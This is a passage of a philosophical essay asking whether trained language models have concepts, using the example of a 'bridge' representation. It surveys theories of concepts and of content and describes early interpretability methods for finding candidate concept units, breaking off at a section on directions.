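# Do Trained AI Models Have Concepts, and How Could Their Acquisition Be Explained Mechanistically?

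## What is a concept, and what would it take for a network to have one?

Concepts, as philosophers and cognitive scientists use the term, are the components of thoughts. A person who thinks that the bridge is closed uses a concept of bridges and a concept of being closed. Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently about bridges and most other things, but researchers disagree about whether anything inside them counts as a concept. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that training gives these models internal representations that serve some of the functions concepts serve in people. They reject the deflationary view that a language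 model only reproduces statistical patterns in which words tend to follow which. If they are right, the next question is whether the parts of the network and the course of its training can explain how it acquired these representations.

### One concept and its jobs

By convention, capitals indicate a concept and quotation marks indicate a word, so BRIDGE is the concept and "bridge" is the English word. The word also names a card game and a piece of dental work, and a French speaker can have the concept BRIDGE without knowing the word.

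Someone who has the concept BRIDGE can use it in several ways. She can sort things, grouping a rope footbridge, a motorway overpass and a plank over a ditch together and leaving out the pier next to them. She can draw inferences, concluding from news of a bridge downstream that there is something there to cross and that she can probably cross it without getting wet. She can also combine BRIDGE with other concepts to form thoughts she may never have had before, such as that no bridge made of ice would last until April. One of these abilities can exist without the others. For example, a pigeon might learn to peck at photographs of bridges without drawing any conclusions from them.

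The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and serves as a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought. A looser definition, which does not require consciousness, is an internal representation that a system can apply to many instances, use in inference and combine with others. Accounts differ over which of these abilities are essential and what form the representation takes.

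### Accounts of what concepts are

The classical theory holds that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does. The standard example is BACHELOR, with UNMARRIED and MAN as its parts. BRIDGE is harder to define. "A structure that carries a path over an obstacle" excludes aqueducts, which carry water, and perhaps raised drawbridges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* entry reports two general problems with the theory. First, philosophers have produced hardly any uncontested definitions, despite decades of work on KNOWLEDGE alone. Second, people judge that apples are fruit faster than they judge that plums are, which the theory doesn't explain, since both meet the definition equally well.

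Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, does explain it. On this account a concept encodes properties that instances typically have, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. Exemplar theory replaces the summary with a few remembered cases, so that a person classes a new bridge by its likeness to bridges she has met. Both rest on similarity, and similarity has a simple mathematical form. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives one measure of how far apart two objects *a* and *b* are:

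Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

xᵢ(a) is the value of object *a* on property *i*, such as its length, and wᵢ is the importance of that property. A smaller sum means the objects are more alike. Otsuka pairs the classical theory with the expert systems of early AI, which stored knowledge as a hierarchy of definitions, and the similarity theories with modern networks, which represent words and images as points in a space. Otsuka bases these pairings only on mathematical form and does not infer from them that people and machines work alike.

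Similarity also fails to explain some features of concepts. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. Prototypes also combine badly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, though neither typical pets nor typical fish are. The "theory theory" addresses the dog example by treating a concept as something like a term in a small scientific theory. On this view, even a child has a basic theory of biology, in which being a dog depends on hidden properties rather than looks.

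Jerry Fodor argued instead that most concepts that correspond to single words have no such internal structure. On his view, called conceptual atomism, BRIDGE is an unstructured symbol that is about bridges because of a relation between the symbol and bridges in the world. A person's beliefs about bridges can vary to any degree without changing what the symbol is about.

All these theories usually take concepts to be representations inside the thinker. A group of philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, among them Michael Dummett, deny this and say that a concept is an ability. To have CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Dummett's argument is that an inner symbol would itself need interpreting, so that positing one only postpones the explanation. Defenders of inner representations reply that abilities leave too much unexplained, in particular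 how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. (There is also a tradition, following Gottlob Frege, on which concepts are abstract meanings that thinkers grasp.)

For networks, whether concepts are representations or abilities matters more than whether they are prototypes or exemplars. If concepts are abilities, good enough behaviour settles whether a network has them, and researchers who look inside it are looking for whatever underlies the ability. If concepts are representations, behaviour is only evidence that the network has them. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program shows how a system can have an ability without a matching representation. It may make good sense to say that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, although its programmers know that no part of it represents such a rule.

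Edouard Machery drew a more radical conclusion from the variety of theories. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argued that a person typically has several bodies of knowledge for one category, such as a prototype, some exemplars and a theory, and that these have too little in common to form one scientific kind. He concluded that the notion of a concept "ought to be eliminated from psychology". A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that this conclusion is far stronger than the evidence supports. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* (2010), Weiskopf objects that Machery changed the subject by defining concepts as bodies of knowledge, when a long tradition takes them to be constituents of thoughts. He also argues that the evidence supports the view that we have many kinds of concept rather than none.

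Ruth Millikan introduced a distinction that helps settle much of this disagreement. A concept is the representation, and a conception is the information that goes with it. A single concept BRIDGE can then give a thinker access to a prototype, memories of particular bridges and some knowledge of engineering, and the thinker can use different parts of this information at different times. If we find a store of facts about bridges in a network, or a cluster of similar bridge pictures, we have not yet found the representation that connects them.

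### Three questions in one

Saying that a network has the concept BRIDGE can mean that some state inside it is about bridges. A representation's content is what it is about, and this determines when a system applies the representation correctly. A pier activating the state would be a mistake if the state's content is bridges, but neither correct nor incorrect if the state has no content. Theories of where content comes from differ on how far it depends on causal links, history or use.

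Asking whether a network has a concept can instead mean asking whether a state that has content is a concept or some simpler kind of representation. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, so something in them sorts sounds into two categories. But hearing an /r/ does not require a representation that the hearer could use in deliberate thinking, so the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science denies that such categories are concepts just because they are categories. Many theorists draw the line with Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982), which requires that anyone who can think that the bridge is old and that the shop is closed can also think that the shop is old and that the bridge is closed.

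A further question is whether a network's concept is the same as the human one, and the accounts above differ on this. For an atomist, two thinkers share a concept if their symbols refer to the same thing, so a man who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has the concept ARTHRITIS. For a theory theorist, a concept gets its content from its place in a whole body of belief. This makes it hard to explain how any two people could share a concept, which critics count against the theory. Two concepts may also differ even if they refer to the same thing. Babylonian astronomers, for example, had two concepts of Venus without knowing that both referred to the same planet. Similarly, a network might have a representation that refers to bridges but is not the human concept BRIDGE.

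Much recent work treats these questions as one. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) takes as its core question whether language models have concepts with the key properties of human ones. If they don't, they could still have concepts of another kind. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) derives the properties that a representation of concepts needs from human abilities, the first of which is learning from a few noisy examples. Those properties are sensible design goals for an engineer, but using them to test whether a system has concepts would exclude every slow learner, regardless of what it had learned.

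The word also has technical senses. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models judge their own answers consistently, uses "concept" for a general idea or category and does not count the Industrial Revolution as one. The encyclopedia's examples, by contrast, include concepts of individuals such as Ursula von der Leyen. In *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a concept is a hidden variable in the process that produces text, and its values match attributes people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment. A concept in this sense is content that a network might represent. Finding that a network tracks such variables is evidence about what its states represent, but on its own is little evidence about whether the network can draw inferences with those representations or recombine them.

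### How a network works

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer consists of units, or "neurons", and each unit produces one number, its activation. In a simple network a unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a further number, the bias *b*, and passes the total through a function that often sets negative totals to zero:

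activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give it an activation of 1. Inputs of 0 and 1 give a total of −1.5, so its activation is zero. The activations of all the units in a layer form a list called the activation vector. A layer with 4,000 units has a vector of 4,000 numbers, which we can picture as a point in 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of units.

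In a language model the input is text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The program shows the model a stretch of real text and compares its prediction with the token that in fact follows. A number called the loss measures the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the text runs "the Golden Gate" and the model gives "Bridge" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how a tiny change in it would alter the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

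new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over huge amounts of text. No step refers to bridges or concepts. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions, and it never learns distinctions that don't improve them.

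Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a series of blocks, each of which adds something to it. Every block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of ordinary units of roughly the kind described above. For example, the starting vector for the token "bridge" carries only information about the word in general. If "San Francisco" came earlier in the sentence, attention layers can add that information, so that in later blocks the vector represents something closer to one particular bridge. The last stage converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

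A network's activations come and go with each input, as a person's thought of a bridge does. Its weights stay fixed after training and dispose it to produce certain activations when bridges come up. A network that has the concept BRIDGE keeps it between uses, so having the concept depends on the weights, although researchers usually detect it in the activations.

### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

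A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In a network, candidate vehicles include single units, directions in a layer's activation space and whole patterns of activation. Candidate contents include bridges, fur and the past tense.

Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" both for parts of a network and for the things those parts represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay addressed to these researchers, collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which makes features parts of the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which makes features parts of dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly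 used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but elsewhere used it for directions and neurons. The essay suggests asking separately what a model represents and how it represents it, because a researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, she may correctly locate a direction that the model's answers about bridges depend on, but think it represents bridges when it represents famous landmarks.

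### What a mechanistic explanation explains

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by citing the parts of a system, what those parts do and how they are organised. A redescription only restates the phenomenon, as when someone says that a powder causes hallucinations because of its hallucinogenic power, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, make the same objection to the remark that a language model merely predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. The remark is true but identifies no cause of any particular answer. The objection applies equally to more favourable descriptions. "It writes well about bridges because it has the concept BRIDGE" explains little until someone says which states of the network make up the concept and what they do.

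Philosophers of science distinguish etiological mechanistic explanations, which identify what caused something, from constitutive ones, which describe what is happening inside it. An etiological explanation of why a balloon expands is that somebody heated it, while a constitutive explanation is that its molecules now move faster and strike the skin harder. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction for memory, separating how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from how people encode episodes.

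For a trained network, the constitutive question is how it uses a concept, such as that of a bridge: which layers form the representation, what later layers take from it, and how the network's answer changes if someone alters it. The etiological question is how the network came to work that way. "It was trained on a lot of text about bridges" is a true causal answer to the second question, but it isn't mechanistic because it leaves out everything between the text and the finished weights. A mechanistic account of acquisition would explain how errors on that text changed the weights, in what order, and why the result was one reusable representation rather than many separate associations. Researchers could fully understand how the trained network uses the concept and still not know how it acquired it.

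### What possession might require

Much of the thinking about the minimum requirements for having a concept comes from work on animals, where the same difficulty arose earlier. Allen and Hauser (1991) asked when the kinds of behaviour that go with human concepts would justify crediting an animal with concepts. *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007) argues that the two sides of that debate had no agreed criteria. Paternoster proposes four criteria: abstraction, directedness (being aimed at something), multimodality (drawing on more than one sense), and off-line processing (using the concept when nothing present calls for it). Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions of the generality constraint, dismisses some as ill-motivated, and argues that the rest are compatible with concepts in invertebrates. For language models, Beckmann and Queloz discuss whether a state responds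 to the right things and only to them, whether it plays a causal role in behaviour, and whether the system can apply it wrongly.

The table lists these demands roughly from weakest to strongest, though a system might meet one demand and fail a weaker one. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities would read each row as a demand on behaviour alone.

| Requirement | What it would take for BRIDGE | Who discusses it |
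|---|---|---|
| Selective response | Some internal state responds to bridges, and most strongly to bridges only | Beckmann and Queloz |
| Causal role | The system's behaviour concerning bridges depends on that state | Beckmann and Queloz |
| Possible error | Some standard beyond the system's own response makes it wrong to apply the state to a pier | Beckmann and Queloz |
| Abstraction | The state covers bridges that share no appearance or wording | Paternoster |
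| Off-line use | The system can use the state when no bridge is present or under discussion | Paternoster |
| Inference | The state leads to suitable conclusions, such as that one can cross | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on abilities |
| Limited recombination | The system can join BRIDGE with some other concepts in new thoughts | Carruthers, on weaker versions of the constraint |
| Full generality | The system can join BRIDGE with every concept of a suitable kind that it has | Evans, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
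| Deliberate thought | BRIDGE can figure in conscious deliberation | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |

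## What could make a network's internal states be about anything?

Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature, or direction in activation space, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in photographs, and in descriptions that never name it. As they point out, a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the feature is about the bridge. Any model that predicts text well will contain states that correlate with whatever shaped the text, but a state can correlate with something without being about it, as a rash does with measles.

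A theory of content has to supply what correlation lacks. It has to pick out what B is about from candidates that include bridges, the word "bridge", and contexts in which "bridge" is likely to come next. It also has to leave room for error. And it has to do this without relying on our reading of B, because the blue line on a map is about a river only thanks to the people who make and use maps. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call meaning that needs no outside interpreter "intrinsic". (Some philosophers think all content is partly an interpreter's gloss, but the theories below assume otherwise.)

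### The sceptical case

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead only to more entries, never to a thing in the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the models seem to face the same problem. The vector for "bridge" may lie close to the vectors for "river" and "tunnel", but that closeness doesn't connect it to anything in the world.

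The best-known version of this worry comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. In the original story, the octopus fails when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part, since current models often give plausible answers to such questions. They allow that the castaways might never notice the switch, which makes the case harder to answer. If a castaway asks whether the rope bridge will hold, the octopus sends whatever reply fits the earlier messages, without knowing that bridges exist or that anyone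 could fall, so all the meaning comes from the castaways.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack intentions of that kind. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect that most people would still judge her statement false. They conclude that her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her audience understood it differently. On their view, if a model produces "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," nothing settles who was wearing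 whose glasses.

They then extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning on their own and could have been given endlessly many different meanings. Conventions give them their established meanings, but conventions differ between communities, and a speaker's intention determines which ones apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

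They argue that models lack intentions partly on the grounds that training on text gives no information about the things words refer to. This reason fails if B and its neighbours have content, though a state with content is still not an intention. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an output gets its meaning from the internal representations behind it. If so, and if talk of dental bridges activates some state other than B, that state could determine which sort of bridge the word means without an intention. Sita's case doesn't decide between these views, because the concept that led her to say "bat" and her intention in saying it pick out the same animal.

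### Causal and informational theories

Smoke carries information about fire, and perhaps B is about bridges in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set out several versions of this idea. In Fred Dretske's strict version (1981), a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Others require only that the state raises the probability:

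P(bridge | B) > P(bridge)

Suppose that 1 in 100 passages of text concerns a real bridge, but that 80 in 100 of the passages that activate B do. B then carries information about bridges in the weaker sense, but not in the strict sense, because novels and false reports activate it too. Suppose also that 99 in 100 of the passages that activate B contain a word or phrase for a bridge. On these figures, B is a better sign that a passage contains such a word or phrase than that it concerns a real bridge.

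The model has no direct contact with bridges, but it is connected to them through text. Bridges affect commuters, engineers and journalists, whose writing shapes the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with the way most of us come to think about enriched uranium, which we know only through other people. They also note that language reflects some features of the world it describes. Narratives, for example, tend to give events in the order in which they happened. But bridges, writers' beliefs about bridges and the words they chose are all among the causes of B, and we can't tell from a causal connection alone which of these B is about.

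It also does not allow for error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with a frog whose neural state usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. If a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about flies-or-bees, and it is never wrong. Likewise, if piers sometimes activate B, then B is about bridges-or-piers. Dretske proposed that what a state indicates towards the end of a learning period fixes its content. This suits networks, whose training has a clear end, but if the training text was full of invented bridges and of piers that people had called bridges, B never indicated only real bridges. Jerry Fodor suggested instead that wrong causes depend on right ones, so that bees set off the frog's state only because flies do, and not the other way round. For a text-only model, this seems to favour the view that B is about words, since bridges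 can affect B only through words.

### Training as a history of selection

Teleosemantics adds history to the causal account. On this view, what a state represents depends on what its history gives it the function of responding to, even if other things also set it off. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but we have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and making noise isn't. For the same kind of reason, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When one fires where there is no edge, it has malfunctioned and so misrepresented the scene.

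Learning can create functions as well as evolution can. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this to argue that language models can overcome the vector grounding problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, has the function of doing so, and guides the system's behaviour because of the information it carries.
2. States in a language model carry information about the world, by way of the people who wrote the training text.
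3. Training is a form of selection. It stabilises internal states that help the model meet its objective, so a state can persist because of what it did earlier.
4. Some training selects states because they track things outside language.
5. These states therefore represent those things, and the outputs they cause are meaningful too.

Step 4 is the hard one, because training on next-token prediction rewards only the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with two arguments that predicting tokens is only a model's proximate function, and that it can serve further functions that involve the world.

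Post-training is the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more probable. Suppose people are comparing answers about the length of the Humber Bridge and consider only accuracy. Training then strengthens whatever states led to the right answer. That answer is right because of the bridge's actual length, not because of how often any phrase appears in text. A state can have the function of tracking bridges even if it sometimes fails to do so, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even if it sometimes fails.

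This argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it faces two objections. First, judges reward what they believe, so if they all share a misconception, training will favour it. A defender can reply that the judges were still trying to select for truth, and that a selection process can establish a function without being perfect. The second objection, about timing, is harder to answer. B probably formed before post-training, when the network was trained only on prediction. If preference tuning left B as it was and changed only how later layers use it, it isn't obvious that B persists because it tracks bridges.

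The other argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call more controversial, is that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough to make a model's internal states be about something. There are far more ways to write that a bridge has closed than there are states the bridge can be in. A model could memorise the wordings, but it needs fewer parameters if it tracks whether the bridge is open and works out the likely wordings from that. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed a tile in those activations from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

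Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only for limited domains, because Othello has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, and ordinary text has neither. Goldstein and Levinstein add that Othello's rules are themselves a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. A model that tracks an Othello board may therefore be more like one that tracks the grammar of a sentence than one that tracks a physical bridge.

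*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection, questioning what this sort of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether models understand anything. But the result would still matter to the question of concepts, because it would mean that B can be right or wrong about bridges. A concept of bridges has to meet that condition, though much simpler representations also meet it.

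### Butlin's argument about chatbots

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used a similar theory to argue that pure language models cannot have the concepts needed to understand human language, but that chatbots could. On his account, a system's parts represent what the whole system needs information about to do its job. A medical triage chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with a patient, so it will probably contain states about skin and rashes. The job of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was to continue text in a likely way, which requires information about the words "skin" and "rash" but not about skin or rashes themselves.

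GPT-3 could nonetheless answer 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test without worked examples. Butlin's explanation was that likely sentences tend to be true. The model need not represent that John succeeded Richard I as king of England, only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He added that we should expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions. People can use GPT-3 to look up facts, but that doesn't make this its function. A thing's function depends on the performance that guided its making or modification, so a chisel doesn't acquire the function of opening paint tins just because somebody uses it to open one.

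By this standard, most systems people now talk to belong with the chatbots. Post-training changes the model itself, and developers do it to get accurate and helpful answers, so accuracy is part of what the system is for. This is even clearer when an assistant uses tools, such as checking traffic reports to decide whether to send a lorry over a bridge, because its success then depends on whether the bridge is open.

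Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. A photograph is a more direct trace of a bridge than a description is, but if a model learns only to predict which caption goes with which picture, its task still concerns captions and pictures rather than bridges. They argue that linking the word "bridge" to an image connects one representation to another and leaves open what connects either to the world.

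So Butlin's negative verdict still applies to models that have had no post-training, except where prediction alone selects for states that track the world. His positive verdict is less secure than it looks, because he inferred what a triage chatbot would represent by assuming it would be built in the most likely way, with a running record of the patient's symptoms. Today's assistants were first trained to predict text, and they may get many of their answers right through the same word statistics that he thought explained GPT-3's answers to trivia questions. The function of the whole system doesn't show which internal states carry it out, so finding out requires tests on the network's internals. Butlin also held that representations count as concepts only if the system can recombine them.

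### Borrowing content from other speakers

Most people can think about viruses although they know very little about them. Social externalists explain this by saying that the content of a concept can depend on what a word means in the thinker's community. The man with the false belief about arthritis is one of their standard cases. Butlin used the idea to argue that a chatbot's concepts could refer to the same things as ours, and he identified three ways in which the borrowing might work:

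- **Deference:** the system is disposed to correct its use of a word to match expert use. If a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo and the user corrects it, it should stop.
- **A shared tradition:** the system treats its own concept and the public word as automatically having the same reference.
- **Reliance on reports:** the system activates its state when other people say that the thing is present, as a novice birdwatcher might detect curlews by listening to an expert.

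B fits the last of these well, because a text-only model can detect bridges only through people's reports. Deference is less straightforward. People's usage constantly corrects the model during training, but the weights are fixed afterward, so a correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Whether this is enough for deference depends on how lasting the disposition to defer must be.

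A related theory, from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, holds that a name like "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers links our use of it to an original naming. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue a language model's words can refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. Kripke, however, required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design substitutes for this intention, because developers build models to carry on past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on reference by mechanical repetition. New names remain a puzzle because, as Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out, models seem able to name things they have just made, such as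 parts of a picture built out of typed characters, and no earlier speaker could have passed those names on.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to AI systems. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives Lucie a score of 550 and turns down her mortgage application. Lucie asks what makes "550" mean a credit score. The bank shows her the calculations, but these don't answer her question, because the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films if it had been trained on other data. The difference lies in SmartCredit's history, in which programmers trained it to match scores that human credit assessors had given past applicants. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should explain the content of AI systems by facts outside them, but that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, so they try to remove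 the human details and keep the general structure. Applied to B, this approach would make the history of the training text more important than whether the model has anything like a speaker's intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think deference cannot replace intentions so easily. Suppose Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and passes this on without knowing which kind of bat it was. Her report means what the original speaker intended, so the chain still starts with an intention. A language model has learned from millions of speakers, and it isn't obvious whose usage it has borrowed. This could matter for B, because the French word "pont" also covers the deck of a ship. If a deck activates B, that would be a mistake by English standards but not by French ones.

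### Roles and resemblances

According to functional role semantics, a concept gets its content from its role in a system of thought. B would be about bridges if it led to conclusions such as "there is something to cross" and "the crossing might be closed." Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models could learn such roles from text, because people use those concepts when they write. They also point out that reference cannot be the whole of meaning, since "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist.

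Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If every connection contributes to content, any change in the model's other beliefs about rivers could change what B means. It is also hard to get from a pattern of inferences to the conditions under which a thought is true. Ned Block, who developed the theory, originally included a concept's links to perception and action in its role, but text-only models don't perceive or act in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether a statistical link between "bridge" and "cross" counts as an inference. Finally, if B makes the model conclude that a pier leads to the far shore, we can call this a mistake only if we have a standard for what B should make the model conclude, and a list of B's effects doesn't provide one.

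Structural theories compare a mind to a map. The dots on a map are about towns partly because the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. Anders Søgaard has developed this idea into the most direct reply to the octopus argument. He argues that patterns in how words occur together are similar across languages, and match patterns in non-linguistic data, because people everywhere write about the same world. Those patterns might therefore be enough to work out what the words refer to. An octopus with enough messages could in principle match its network of signals to the islands, as one might match an unlabelled map to a coastline.

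Some experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein describe support the premise that text preserves this kind of structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the locations of real places off the activations of Llama 2, a text model from Meta. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with a few examples describing where the 1 was. Given examples for north and east, GPT-3 could answer correctly for south and west. Given examples of shades of red written as numbers, it could also work out the numbers for blues.

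But in these experiments GPT-3 needed the examples in the prompt. It could also adapt when Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids so that the directions no longer matched ordinary usage. So its structure of directions fitted more than one arrangement, and the examples determined which one applied. This is a general problem for structural theories, because almost anything resembles almost anything else in some structural respect. Defenders of these theories, such as Nicholas Shea, add that a resemblance gives a state content only if the system's success depends on that resemblance. This condition requires an account of what counts as success for the system, which brings in something close to the functions of teleosemantics.

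### Bridges, words or contexts?

Some candidates for B's content are fairly easy to rule out. B is not about the English word "bridge", because it also responds to "pont" and to descriptions that use neither word. If B is inactive when a text is about the card game, that confirms this. B is also not about contexts in which "bridge" comes next if it is active after "They closed the bridge because", since the next word there will almost certainly be something else.

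A better alternative is that B is about bridge-talk, meaning text about bridges in any language, rather than bridges themselves. A text-only model encounters bridges only through such text, so no record of when B is active could show which of the two B is about. Only a theory of content can settle that question.

If a newspaper mistakenly reports that a bridge has opened at a village, the report activates B. If B's content is bridge-talk, this activation is not an error, because the article is about a bridge. Even if B's content is bridges, the activation alone is not a mistake, just as thinking of a bridge while reading a novel is not a mistake. The model makes an error when it applies the concept, for instance by telling a driver that she can cross the river at the village. The table gives each theory's account of B in a text-only model.

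| Theory | What B is about | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or informational | Bridge-talk at least as much as bridges | Nothing, unless the theory singles out a learning period or a privileged cause |
| Teleosemantics, after training on prediction alone | Bridge-talk, except where prediction selected for tracking bridges themselves | B misreads what a text is about |
| Teleosemantics, after training for accuracy | Bridges, if B was selected for tracking them | B responds to a pier and leads to a false answer |
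| Functional role | Whatever fits B's part in the model's inferences | B leads to a conclusion that it ought not to |
| Structural resemblance | Whatever shares the structure that the model's success depends on | B stands in the wrong relations to other states, such as those for the river's two banks |
| Social externalism | Bridges, as speakers use the word | Competent speakers would reject the application |

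Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about whether content is exactly determinate, because they see theories of representation as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. This is reasonable for the frog, since we can explain why it strikes without deciding whether its state is about flies or about small dark moving things. It is less satisfying for B, because the octopus argument was meant to show that language models deal only in talk, and a theory that cannot distinguish bridges from talk about bridges has not answered that argument.

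Teleosemantics can distinguish representing bridges from representing talk about bridges, but it has an odd consequence. B might be about bridge-talk when only training for prediction has shaped it, and about bridges once training for accuracy has given it a new function, even though exactly the same inputs activate it throughout. A researcher with a complete record of B's activations could not tell which it represented without knowing how the model had been trained.

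## How are candidate concepts found inside a network?

Researchers have to find B before they can argue about what it represents. A trained network's internal states aren't labeled, so researchers search its activations for states that respond selectively to something, such as bridges. Selective response is the weakest of the requirements for having a concept, so a state found this way is only a candidate.

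### One neuron per concept

The simplest guess is that each concept has its own neuron. David Bau and colleagues tested this on image networks in 2017 with a method they called network dissection. They took photographs with outlined and labelled contents, recorded where in each photograph a unit responded strongly, and compared that region with the outlines. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, give the score for a unit and a concept, which for bridges is:

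overlap = (area that is both strongly active and bridge) ÷ (area that is either)

Suppose a unit is strongly active over 100 square centimetres of the photographs, bridges also cover 100, and the two regions share 50. Together they cover 150, so the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or one third. A unit counts as a bridge detector if its overlap exceeds a chosen threshold.

Many units passed such tests but matched concepts only loosely. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that a part of a model represents a concept if it activates for the concept's instances, and if removing or altering it changes what the concept contributes to the model's predictions. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but he found that the single units credited with representing them often activate only weakly for their instances and do not play the concept's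 role in predictions. In other early results reported by Lee and colleagues, weighted combinations of units matched concepts better than single units did, and descriptions such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" fitted single units better than one-word labels.

Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is true of biological neurons too. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found a few neurons in language models that seem to respond to only one thing, such as French text. Switching off a French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model about a hundred times larger. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one such word, the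 summed activations of three neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other phrases they tested, although none of the three neurons could do this alone.

### Directions instead of neurons

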